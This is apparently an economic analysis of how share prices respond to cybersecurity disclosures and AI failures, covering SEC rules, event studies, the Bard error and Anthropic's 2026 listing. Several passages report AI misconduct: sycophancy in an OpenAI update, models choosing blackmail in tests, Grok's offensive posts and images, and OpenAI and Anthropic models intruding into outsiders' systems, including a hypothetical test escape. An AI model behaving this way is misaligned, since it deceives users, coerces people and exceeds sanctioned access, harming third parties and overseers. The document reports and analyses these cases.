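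Share prices reacted more strongly to Form 8-K filings than to other disclosures, even after Bell allowed for the severity of the incident. Bell suggests that the filings contain better information or are easier for investors to use. The difference already existed before the rule, so the rule did not create it. The stronger reaction also does not necessarily mean that filing costs shareholders more in the end. A prompt filing concentrates the loss in a few days, but if investors learn of a breach gradually through customer letters, some of the loss will fall outside a short event window.

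The SEC's rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024 in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* and found that investors were largely indifferent to them. This is not very surprising, because the descriptions concern committees and procedures, and companies tend to copy each other's wording. Investors' indifference to these descriptions is poor evidence of how they would react to an actual failure.

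### The campaign to repeal the rule

The five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05, and repeated the request in their letter of April 2026. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) summarises their case. They argue that companies have to disclose attacks while they are still under way, which distracts the people responding and can alert the attackers. They add that early statements are often incomplete, and that shareholders may sue over the omissions. They also consider the Attorney General's power to delay a disclosure too narrow and too complicated to be useful.

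The complaint about incomplete filings has some support, since half of the first 26 companies had to amend theirs and Bell found that first filings became less specific. But investors still reacted more to these filings than to other disclosures, which is evidence against the claim that they contain little useful information. The associations also point out that banks already report incidents to their regulators in confidence. Those reports help the regulators, but shareholders can't see them when deciding whether to sell.

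If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, companies could still disclose incidents under Item 8.01, and would still have to avoid misleading investors. Repeal would remove the fixed deadline for disclosure and probably make concealment less risky. Researchers would also lose a sample that depends less than most on which incidents newspapers choose to cover or companies are willing to disclose.

The SEC has shown little urgency about the request. Its chair, Paul Atkins, began a review of company disclosure rules in January 2026. Haughey (2026), in *Securities Alert*, lists the proposals the agency had made by 1 September, including the repeal of its climate disclosure rules. None of them concerned Item 1.05, though a wider proposal on disclosure practices was still to come. One would let companies publish full reports every six months instead of every three, which would make Form 8-K more important as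 a source of news between reports. The SEC proposed another large change to disclosure rules on 13 November, but it dealt with executives' and directors' pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). When Anthropic's shares began trading six days later, the SEC had still not proposed abolishing the four-day deadline.

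## Share prices after AI failures at listed companies

The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents doesn't cover most AI failures, so researchers have no official filings to start from. They have to find cases in news reports, databases or records of fines, and decide which ones AI caused. Only a few researchers have done this, and most of the companies they studied use AI but don't develop it.

### A sample of 120 failures

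*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small firms' shares fell more than large firms', and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

If the cumulative abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 4%, as in MacKinlay's power calculations, the average loss across 120 events would have to exceed about 0.7% to be significant at the 5% level. The largest studies of data breaches found losses of about 0.3%, which would usually be too small to detect with 120 events. A significant result may therefore mean that AI failures cost shareholders more than breaches do, but noise in the returns could also have inflated the estimate.

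The ranking by type is less certain than the overall loss. With four groups of 30 failures each and the same noise, two groups would have to differ by about two percentage points for the difference to be significant. The order still makes economic sense, because a customer who gets a wrong answer has an immediate reason to stop paying, while the people harmed by an unfair hiring or lending system often didn't buy it. In the formula for software vendors, λ would be higher for inaccuracy than for unfairness.

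Studies of breaches found no steady trend towards larger losses. AI failures may have become more costly because companies now earn more from AI, or because newspapers have begun to cover more serious cases. Song and colleagues published their study in November 2024, so it does not cover the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

The result for small firms does not apply straightforwardly to AI developers. A small firm may lose more because the failed service is a large part of its business. Anthropic is large, but almost all of its value depends on its models, so in this respect it may resemble a small firm more than it resembles Alphabet.

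### What counts as an AI failure

Some studies with "AI" in the title are only partly about AI. *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) treats 31 fines under Europe's data protection law as penalties for violating AI ethics. These include fines against British Airways and Ticketmaster for ordinary data breaches.

Choosing the event date is also a problem. British Airways disclosed its breach in 2018, and in July 2019 the UK regulator announced that it intended to fine the company £183 million. The final fine, in October 2020, was £20 million. An event study centred on the day of the final fine measures the reaction to a penalty much smaller than investors had been told to expect, which was good news for shareholders.

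*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, examined market reactions to three pieces of news about bias: Amazon's hiring algorithm, which marked down women's CVs; complaints that the Apple Card offered women lower credit limits; and Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. It found no consistent reaction and concluded there was no evidence that markets discipline companies for biased AI.

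However, Chinchankar averaged the returns of ten large technology companies instead of using the return of the company in the news. If Amazon had fallen by 3% and the other nine had not moved, the average would have fallen by only 0.3%, and gains at Amazon's rivals could have offset even that. The thesis also dates the Apple Card news to 19 November 2019, more than a week after the complaints and the resulting investigation made headlines. Gebru's dismissal arose from a dispute over research and staff, not a model failure.

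The thesis's check on its method raises doubts about the method. Chinchankar tested it on Bill Gates's departure from Microsoft's board and found an average abnormal gain of 8.4% across the ten companies, with a test statistic of 12.3. Gates left on 13 March 2020, when the pandemic was moving share prices by several per cent a day. His departure can hardly have added 8% to the value of Tesla and Oracle. All ten companies shared the same event date, so the test treated a common movement in their share prices as ten separate pieces of evidence.

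Even a well-chosen sample of AI failures needs a suitable comparison, because ordinary AI news can also lower share prices. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found a statistically significant average three-day return of −0.176%. A report of an AI failure also reminds investors that the company is spending money on AI, and part of any fall in its share price might be a reaction to that spending.

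Public databases of AI incidents could provide larger samples. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three of them, removes duplicates and compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed. It does not measure share prices, but it distinguishes the provider of a system from the organisation that deployed it, which an event study would also need to do. If Osprey deletes a bank's records, Tarnfield is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and their shares might react very differently. The paper counts a harmful episode and the lawsuits that follow it as one incident, but an event study would have to separate them because investors may learn something new from each.

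The databases have gaps, particularly in finance. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) collected financial incidents and found none of them in four prominent AI incident databases. To show how a better database might work, the paper generated 2,999 artificial records modelled on 20 real incidents. These records can be useful for designing a reporting form, but they contain no evidence of how investors behave.

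### An average loss of 21% at five financial firms

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest published loss, an average short-term CAR of −21.04% after AI incidents. This is roughly 70 times the average loss in the largest studies of data breaches, but the sample of five US banks and financial services firms is one of the smallest.

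A single disaster can produce an average like this. In August 2012 a system error at Knight Capital, a large US broker, placed thousands of unintended orders. According to WatersTechnology's *Risk Management a Challenge When Algos Go Rogue*, the error cost the firm around $440 million and nearly put it out of business. Knight's shares fell by 33% that day and 63% the next. An investor who held them for both days lost 75%, but the CAR would be about −96% because it adds daily abnormal returns instead of compounding them.

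One firm's collapse could account for most of the −21% average CAR. Knight may not have been one of the five firms, but if one of them had fallen as Knight did, the other four would have needed to average only about −2.4%, a fairly ordinary week, to produce that figure. If those four had identical returns, the t-statistic calculated from the spread of the five returns would be about −1.1, which is far from significant.

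A cash loss is also different from a loss of trust. If a trading program loses $440 million, the firm is worth about $440 million less even if no investor or customer changes their opinion of it. The same would be true if an employee had typed the orders. Knight's program followed fixed rules, and the trouble began when staff failed to install new code on one of its servers, so this was an AI failure only under a broad definition of AI.

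Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had lower operating cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms. The incidents may have caused this, but struggling firms may also maintain their systems badly and so have more incidents. Shares in the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. If the industry's returns normally differ from the market's by 0.5% a day, the standard error for five separate events would be about 0.4%, so a 0.13% fall is well within ordinary noise.

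Banks' operational losses are better evidence than their share prices that AI can cost them money. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, combined confidential supervisory records from large US banking groups with data on how many AI-skilled people they employed. Groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. The losses included rare, severe events as well as small, frequent ones. AI may not have caused them all, since a bank that hires many AI specialists is probably also moving more of its business online, where fraudsters can reach it.

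### Expectations after ChatGPT's release

Investors may lower a company's value because they expect AI failures, even before any have happened. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Social Risks of Generative AI* using the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which they treat as the moment many investors first took the technology's risks seriously.

Their model gives each company a probability p of a damaging event, such as a data breach or a lawsuit over discrimination:

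p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk a company faces without AI, z is how intensively it uses AI, and s is how well it manages social risks such as privacy and product safety. Both z and s run from 0 to 1, and η sets how dangerous AI is at a badly managed company. Suppose η is 10% and a company uses AI as much as possible. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the added risk from 6.4% to 2.5%, but raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the risk only from 2.5% to 0.4%. The model therefore predicts that ChatGPT's release would hurt the worst-managed companies most, and that the effect would be greatest among heavy users of AI.

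Ceccarelli and Wang measured s with ESG ratings, which are specialist agencies' scores for companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Their main sample was about 1,800 listed US companies rated by the agency MSCI. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the average CAR was −2.9% for the lowest-rated fifth and about 1.0% for the highest-rated fifth. They emphasise this gap of about four percentage points, which fell to about three after they controlled for industry, size, debt and similar factors.

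As the model predicts, most of the difference came from the lowest-rated companies. The lowest-rated fifth did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while the differences among the better-rated groups were not significant. The ratings also mattered much more for companies with high exposure to AI, meaning those with AI-skilled staff, jobs that AI could perform and large stores of data. Among these companies, each additional rating point (on a scale of 0 to 10) was associated with a CAR about 2.5 points higher. Among the rest, the increase was 0.5 points and not significant.

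Ceccarelli and Wang checked their results with a method designed for companies that share an event date, and the effect of the ratings remained significant (p = 0.01). Other news during the period is a bigger problem. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. New inflation figures and another interest rate decision followed on the ninth and tenth trading days. If low-rated companies respond differently to interest rates and the controls don't capture this, some of the gap is unrelated to AI.

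The results for different event windows fit either explanation.

| End of window, in trading days after the release | Difference in CAR for one extra rating point | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.38 points | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.52 points | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.80 points | 2.8 |
| 15 | 0.75 points | 2.7 |

The effect was not significant over three days. ChatGPT was not front-page news on its first morning, so investors may well have needed a week or two to think about its risks. But share prices over a longer window also reflect more unrelated news.

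A second event makes coincidence less likely. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Low-rated companies again did worse than high-rated ones, especially if they were heavily exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang see the dismissal as a shock to worries about AI safety. It also made the future of the leading AI supplier uncertain, though it is less obvious why that would hurt low-rated companies in particular.

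The study excludes technology firms because it would be hard to separate their AI risks from their expected AI profits. Its results cover companies that might misuse AI, such as retailers and banks, and do not show how investors price the same risk at AI developers.

### Whether the ratings measure the risk

An ESG rating combines many measures, and some, such as water use, have little to do with AI failures like a chatbot leaking customers' records. Ceccarelli and Wang's detailed results suggest that the more relevant measures drive the link between ratings and returns. The social score had a significant effect, but the environmental and governance scores did not. Among 15 narrower scores, the one for privacy and data security had the strongest link with returns (t = 4.6). A link that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 15 scores tested, although only 576 companies had that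 score.

A company rated one point higher in October 2022 was about one percentage point less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023–24. This supports the ratings as a measure of security, but it does not test whether they predict biased decisions, dangerous advice or other model failures.

Rating agencies also disagree with each other. The result held with ratings from S&P Global. With Sustainalytics ratings, the effect pointed the same way but was about half as large as statistical significance would require. It became significant only when Ceccarelli and Wang used the MSCI ratings to correct the Sustainalytics ones for noise, so that version does not independently confirm the result.

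Another approach is to study what companies say about AI. *Does AI bring value to firms?* (Wang and Yen) found that investors place a positive value on the AI risks that US companies describe in their annual reports. Ceccarelli and Wang avoided such texts because they wanted to capture what companies do rather than what they say. The positive result is also open to the same doubt as the research on companies that discuss security, because companies with more valuable AI businesses have more AI risks to describe.

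The study's hardest finding to explain is that, among companies with high AI exposure, shares of the lowest-rated fifth outperformed those of the highest-rated fifth by about 55% over 2023 and 2024. After adjusting for other known sources of return, the difference was about 0.08% a day, or 20% a year. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret it as the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares.

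The later gains are far too large to be just the higher return that investors began to require when prices fell in 2022. If investors value a company's steady profits using a required return of 8% a year, a 4% fall in price means that they now require about 8.3%. Even a 10% fall would add less than one percentage point. Ceccarelli and Wang warn against taking the size of the later gains literally, because the portfolios contain few companies. Some of the low-rated companies may have benefited from AI, or investors may have been too pessimistic about them in December 2022.

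Option prices offer some support for the risk explanation. Around the release, insurance against a large fall in share prices became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies, while analysts' profit forecasts changed no differently for low-rated and high-rated companies. But this relative increase in insurance prices was significant only at the 10% level for the overall rating, and it was not significantly larger for companies with high AI exposure. The results suggest that investors saw more risk in low-rated companies, but they do not show that the risk came from AI.

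### Alphabet and the Bard demonstration

The best-known fall in an AI developer's shares came on 8 February 2023, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost 7.7% of its value, or about $100 billion. That day, Reuters reported an error in the advertisement Google had used on 6 February to announce Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. In the advertisement, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had done so in 2004.

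The market fell 1.1% on the same day. If Alphabet's b was 1.2 and its ordinary daily noise was 2%, the abnormal return was about −6.4% and t was −3.2. Something specific to Alphabet almost certainly happened, but we cannot tell from the calculation which news was responsible. On 7 February Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. On 8 February Google held its own event in Paris, which many viewers thought had less substance.

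The wrong answer could matter to investors mainly as a sign that Google was rushing and that a rival might take some of its search business. It did no direct damage that could explain a loss of this size. Bard was not yet open to the public, so no customer had relied on it, and an error about a telescope was unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The advertisement had also been online for two days, during which Alphabet's shares rose more than 4% in a single session.

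Microsoft's shares help to separate these explanations, much as AMD's did in the Intel example from Johannesson and colleagues. If the error had made investors doubt AI search in general, Microsoft, the other leading company in AI search, should have suffered too, but its shares fell by only 0.3% on 8 February, less than the market. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) applies a related idea more systematically, identifying AI shocks from how relevant asset prices move together.

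Microsoft's experience the following week was close to a controlled comparison. Reviewers found that its Bing demonstration also contained errors, including invented figures in a summary of a clothing company's accounts. These were arguably worse than Bard's mistake, since someone might trade on them. Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall, because investors thought the company had little to lose in search and a great deal to gain.

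In April, Alphabet's shares fell almost 3% in a day after a report that Samsung might replace Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The threat to Google's search business was enough to move the shares that time, even though nobody had found a wrong answer. The error in February may still have contributed to the earlier fall, since investors may have needed an embarrassing example before they took the threat seriously.

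The shares fell another 4% on 9 February but were back at their earlier level by the spring. They ended 2023 about 30% above their price before the fall, while the S&P 500 gained about 15%. By then Google had shown more convincing AI products, and the feared loss of search users had not happened. The $100 billion fall in market value is a poor estimate of what a wrong answer costs an AI developer, because most of it probably reflected a worry about competition that turned out, at least that year, to be exaggerated.

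## What followed when AI developers disclosed failures

Bard's wrong answer about a telescope harmed nobody, and Reuters, not Google, drew attention to it. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers had to explain more serious failures, which they sometimes reported themselves. There are still only a few cases, and most happened at companies without a share price of their own.

| Date | What happened | Who made it public first | Market or customer measure | What else was going on |
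|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | An OpenAI update flattered users | Users | ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500m in March to 700m in August | Fast growth in the use of AI |
| June 2025 | Claude and other models chose blackmail in tests | Anthropic | Anthropic's value rose from $61.5bn in March to $183bn in September | Sales grew about fivefold in eight months |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler | Users | xAI won a US defence contract worth up to $200m six days later | Three rivals won similar contracts |
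| January 2026 | Grok made sexualised images of real people | Users and reporters | xAI raised $20bn; two countries blocked Grok | Investors had probably agreed terms earlier |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI the cause | None that is direct | California sued in November |
| 2026, before its listing | Anthropic's models entered outsiders' systems during tests | Anthropic | Record share offering of $81bn | Very fast sales growth |
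| 24 November 2026 | Staff said unreleased models were too unsafe to release | Employees, through Axios | Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% | Technology shares fell |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next model but reported no failure | Anthropic | Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% | Encryption rumours and index buying |

The column of measures is weak evidence that failures do AI developers little harm, or even some good, because these companies were growing so fast that a sizeable loss could easily go unnoticed.

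### Flattery, blackmail and Grok

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It then published two explanations. In the second, it admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

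Customer numbers are a particularly poor measure of this failure because many people enjoy flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August, some users demanded it back, and the company restored it for paying customers. The share price of Microsoft, which owned a large stake in OpenAI, is also a poor measure. It rose 7.6% on 1 May 2025, two days after OpenAI announced the withdrawal, but Microsoft had published strong quarterly results the evening before.

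Anthropic's disclosure of its blackmail tests came closer to being purely voluntary. The company first described the behaviour in May 2025, in a document released with a new model, and published the full study in June. Investors who valued the company at $183 billion in September could have read both, so the results evidently did not deter them. They might have paid more without the study, but nobody can detect a loss of a few per cent in a valuation that tripled in six months. The study found similar behaviour in competitors' models, which gave customers little reason to switch.

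xAI had no such choice with Grok, because Grok posts its answers publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in some of them. The company apologised four days later and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. The US defence department announced xAI's contract two days after the apology, but it had probably chosen its suppliers before the posts appeared.

Grok's second failure lasted longer and hurt more people. Around the start of 2026, users used it to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, apparent children. xAI announced its $20 billion fundraising on 6 January, while the scandal was still growing. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users, and only later blocked edits that undressed real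 people. Since the images were already public, any loss to xAI came from the failure itself rather than from disclosing it.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported an intrusion into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. The incident combined two of the kinds of failure in the Tarnfield example, because it happened in testing and the agents took unsanctioned action against a real company.

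OpenAI probably gave up less by admitting its role than it seems. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and had strong reason to find out who was responsible. If OpenAI thought there was an 80% chance that someone would trace the attack to its models, then under the earlier model of voluntary disclosure, even a modest penalty for concealment would have made reporting worthwhile. The admission is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a failure that had no victim to investigate it.

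Microsoft's share price is the closest thing to a public price for OpenAI, but it can't be used to measure what the incident cost. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and later fundraising reduced that stake. If Microsoft owned a quarter of a company worth $850 billion and was itself worth $3 trillion, the stake would make up only about 7% of Microsoft's value.

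| Fall in OpenAI's value | Loss to Microsoft | Effect on Microsoft's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.6bn | −0.35% |
| 20% | $42.5bn | −1.4% |
| 72% | $153bn | −5.1% |

If Microsoft's ordinary daily noise is 1.5%, its shares would have to fall by about 5.1% over three days to be significant at the 5% level. OpenAI would have to lose nearly three-quarters of its value to cause that. Any smaller rise or fall in Microsoft's shares after 21 July could easily be noise. A longer window would not help, because it would probably include Microsoft's annual results, which usually come out in the last days of July.

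OpenAI's private valuation doesn't show whether the admission hurt the company either, because too much else changed between March and December. Business customers might have postponed contracts without total sales falling. The delay of OpenAI's share listing is a more likely harm. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing two months after the admission, and Anthropic went on to raise a record sum without having to compete with an OpenAI offering. But safety was only one of Altman's reasons, so the intrusion was at most one cause of the delay.

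The clearest penalty so far is a government lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit came 118 days after OpenAI's admission, far outside the event window of any normal study. It concerns OpenAI's conduct before the attack, not its decision to report the attack, though the admission may make the case easier to prove. But if Hugging Face had identified the culprit first, OpenAI could have faced the same lawsuit plus an accusation of concealment.

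### Anthropic's intrusions and its customers

Anthropic reported a similar failure before its share offering. Its models had entered other organisations' real systems because staff had misconfigured tests that were supposed to be isolated. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part, and the models did not stop at the boundary the testers had intended. Anthropic could still describe this as a test setup mistake, which sounds less alarming than a deliberate attack by a model.

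*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company then completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Buyers therefore did not regard the intrusions as a reason to stay away. The reports may still have cost Anthropic money, because the offer price of $83 already reflected whatever investors thought of them, and nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. If the reports lowered it by 2%, Anthropic's value fell by $30 billion, and the offering would still have set the record.

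Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that safety lapses could hurt it disproportionately with business customers. That is plausible, because a company that has built its reputation on safety has more to lose, and a business that connects Claude to its own systems can suffer much more from an intrusion than someone who uses it to draft letters. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali similarly found that firms with good data privacy scores lost more than others after cyberattacks.

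The same prospectus gives a net revenue retention of about 900%. Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent earlier, usually a year before. It is 100% when increases in spending exactly offset departures and cuts. At 900%, a group that once spent $1 billion now spends $9 billion.

The retention figure shows that existing customers as a group had not turned away from Anthropic, but a substantial reaction to a failure would be hard to see in it. Suppose a disclosure drove away customers who would otherwise have accounted for 5% of the $9 billion. Anthropic would have lost $450 million in annual sales, nearly half of what the group had spent a year earlier, but the remaining customers would spend $8.55 billion and retention would still be 855%. The figure also leaves out companies that considered buying Claude but chose another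 supplier after reading about the intrusions.

A more useful measure would compare customers with different reasons to care, as the study of Home Depot did with stores near a competitor. After an intrusion, for example, a researcher could compare businesses that let Claude act on their systems with those that only let it answer questions. If the first group's spending grew more slowly, that would suggest the incident had cost Anthropic sales, even if both groups were spending far more than before. Only Anthropic has the records needed for this comparison.

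Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 isn't enough to show a penalty for disclosing failures. None of the causes Mowshowitz suggested was a report of a model misbehaving, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

### The report of 24 November

Once Anthropic was listed, it was possible to track the share price of an AI developer itself. An early test came on the fourth day of trading, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. It appeared at 5:45 a.m. in New York, nearly four hours before trading opened, so the event date is unusually clear.

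| Trading day | Closing price | Change | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offer price | |
| 23 November | $87.64 | −9.8% over two days | |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| 25 November | about $82.79 | +1.1% | |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | +2.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.5% |

Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November before recovering to $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). If traders had fully taken the article into account before the market opened, that would explain a low opening price, but not a further fall and partial recovery during the day.

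Shares of other AI companies also fell that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reported that technology shares fell nearly 3%. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 5.9%, after gaining 31% the day before, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell nearly 12%.

The size of Anthropic's abnormal return therefore depends on the benchmark. Its shares did about five percentage points worse than the Nasdaq Composite and 3.5 points worse than the technology sector, but more than five points better than CoreWeave. After only four days of trading, choosing among these benchmarks is mostly guesswork.

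Competitive news further complicates the comparison. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, quotes one technology analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who planned to sell his Anthropic shares because he expected Huang to promote freely downloadable AI models that compete with Claude. Worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran also weighed on AI shares, but three financial firms published favourable first ratings of Anthropic that day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause of the fall was not immediately clear, and it remains unclear.

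The article may well have contributed, but it also contained good news for investors who care mostly about technology. Employees said the companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. That claim could lower Anthropic's expected sales, if the models were too dangerous to release, and also raise investors' opinion of its research.

### The delay announced on 30 November

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The first stage would begin in January instead of November, or later if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed up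 15.9%, a gain of about $260 billion in market value.

This looks like a large reward for caution, and the announcement should have surprised investors. Five weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also noted that the company expected to lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to speed up its own AI research, so a unilateral delay should have worried anyone who believed that.

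A delay might still please shareholders, because it could reduce the chance of a disaster or make harsh regulation less likely. Investors may also have inferred that Anthropic was far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead. But these beliefs would have to be very strong to account for $260 billion, and other news offers simpler explanations.

Over the preceding weekend, people in the industry exchanged rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) attributes much of Monday's rise in Anthropic's stock to these rumours. He also cites a Reuters report from that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Some experts thought the more dramatic claims were wrong.

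Anthropic was also about to join a group of share indices run by MSCI. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares it adds, and usually do so near the close of trading just before the change. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. They had already gained 11% on Friday, before the delay was public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The coming index change may explain part of both rises, though investors had known about it in advance and could have bought earlier.

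中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, attributes the rise in Anthropic's share price to the MSCI index change, favourable ratings from banks, bargain hunting, and Amodei's safety proposals, which, according to the report, eased some investors' worries about how Anthropic develops its models. It does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

If investors had absorbed the essay by the opening, the delay can account for at most the initial 7% rise, which also includes the effects of the weekend's rumours. The shares rose another 8% between the opening and the close, while traders were reacting to the Reuters report and index funds were buying. This limit is rough because the essay was more than 4,000 words long, and some investors may have needed longer than a few hours to decide what they thought of it.

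Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 gained 0.65% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.45%, so the general market explains little of Anthropic's rise. Shares in two security companies rose much more, Palo Alto Networks by 10.1% and CrowdStrike by 8.3%. That fits the rumours, because customers would need help replacing broken encryption, and it is hard to see why a delay in training Claude would make CrowdStrike more valuable. But shares in makers of memory chips and data storage also rose by 6% or more, so investors may have been buying many kinds of technology shares.

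Alphabet's shares rose 7.4% on the same day. Xinhua attributes the rise to a favourable report from the investment bank Jefferies on Google's latest model. The rise could also mean that investors thought the delay would hurt Anthropic and so help a competitor. Because either explanation is possible, the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Even the 15.9% rise is hard to distinguish from noise because the price history is so short. Anthropic's shares had moved by 11% on the previous trading day with no comparable announcement. More importantly, Anthropic had reported no failure, so a perfect measurement would show only what investors think of a voluntary delay. That would help only a little in deciding whether to report an intrusion.

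The effect of a safety disclosure on Anthropic's share price would also be hard to isolate in the following weeks, because two other events could move the price. On 3 December Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) explains that index funds will need to buy the shares. On 15 December, holders of up to 303 million previously restricted securities may become free to sell them. At the 30 November price, these would be worth about $32 billion, or about five times the expected buying.

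### Whether a failure advertises capability

A model that breaks into another company's systems has misbehaved, but it has also shown a skill that investors may value. Suppose Tarnfield, an AI developer worth $100 billion, reports that its model Osprey escaped from a test and entered another company's network. Investors expect lawsuits and lost customers to cost Tarnfield $3 billion. They also decide that Osprey is better at technical work than they had thought, which adds $4 billion to their estimate of the company's value, so its shares rise by 1%.

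The failure still cost Tarnfield $3 billion. If it had demonstrated the same ability in a properly sealed test, its shares would have risen by 4%. An event study measures only the combined effect of the failure and the demonstrated ability, so it would make a costly failure look profitable. To separate the two, researchers would need similar companies that revealed similar abilities without the failure, and there are hardly any.

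Comparing different kinds of failure is more practical. Flattering users or producing sexualised images shows little new technical skill, so any market reaction to those failures should mostly reflect the damage they do to the company, with little offset from investors being impressed by its technology. But those failures happened at OpenAI and xAI, which had no share price at the time. Bard's error made Google look behind, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Anthropic's shares rose while investors were hearing that its models might endanger encryption. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and both share price moves had other explanations, but they suggest that investors may dislike signs that a developer's technology is weak more than signs that it is dangerous.

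If that is right, share prices would encourage developers to publish failures that make their models look formidable and hide those that make them look unreliable or foolish. A user who receives dangerous medical advice from an otherwise mediocre model would benefit less from this kind of openness.

Critics have long suspected AI developers of using warnings as publicity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Such a motive is difficult to prove, and a report can help potential victims defend themselves even if it also serves the company's interests.

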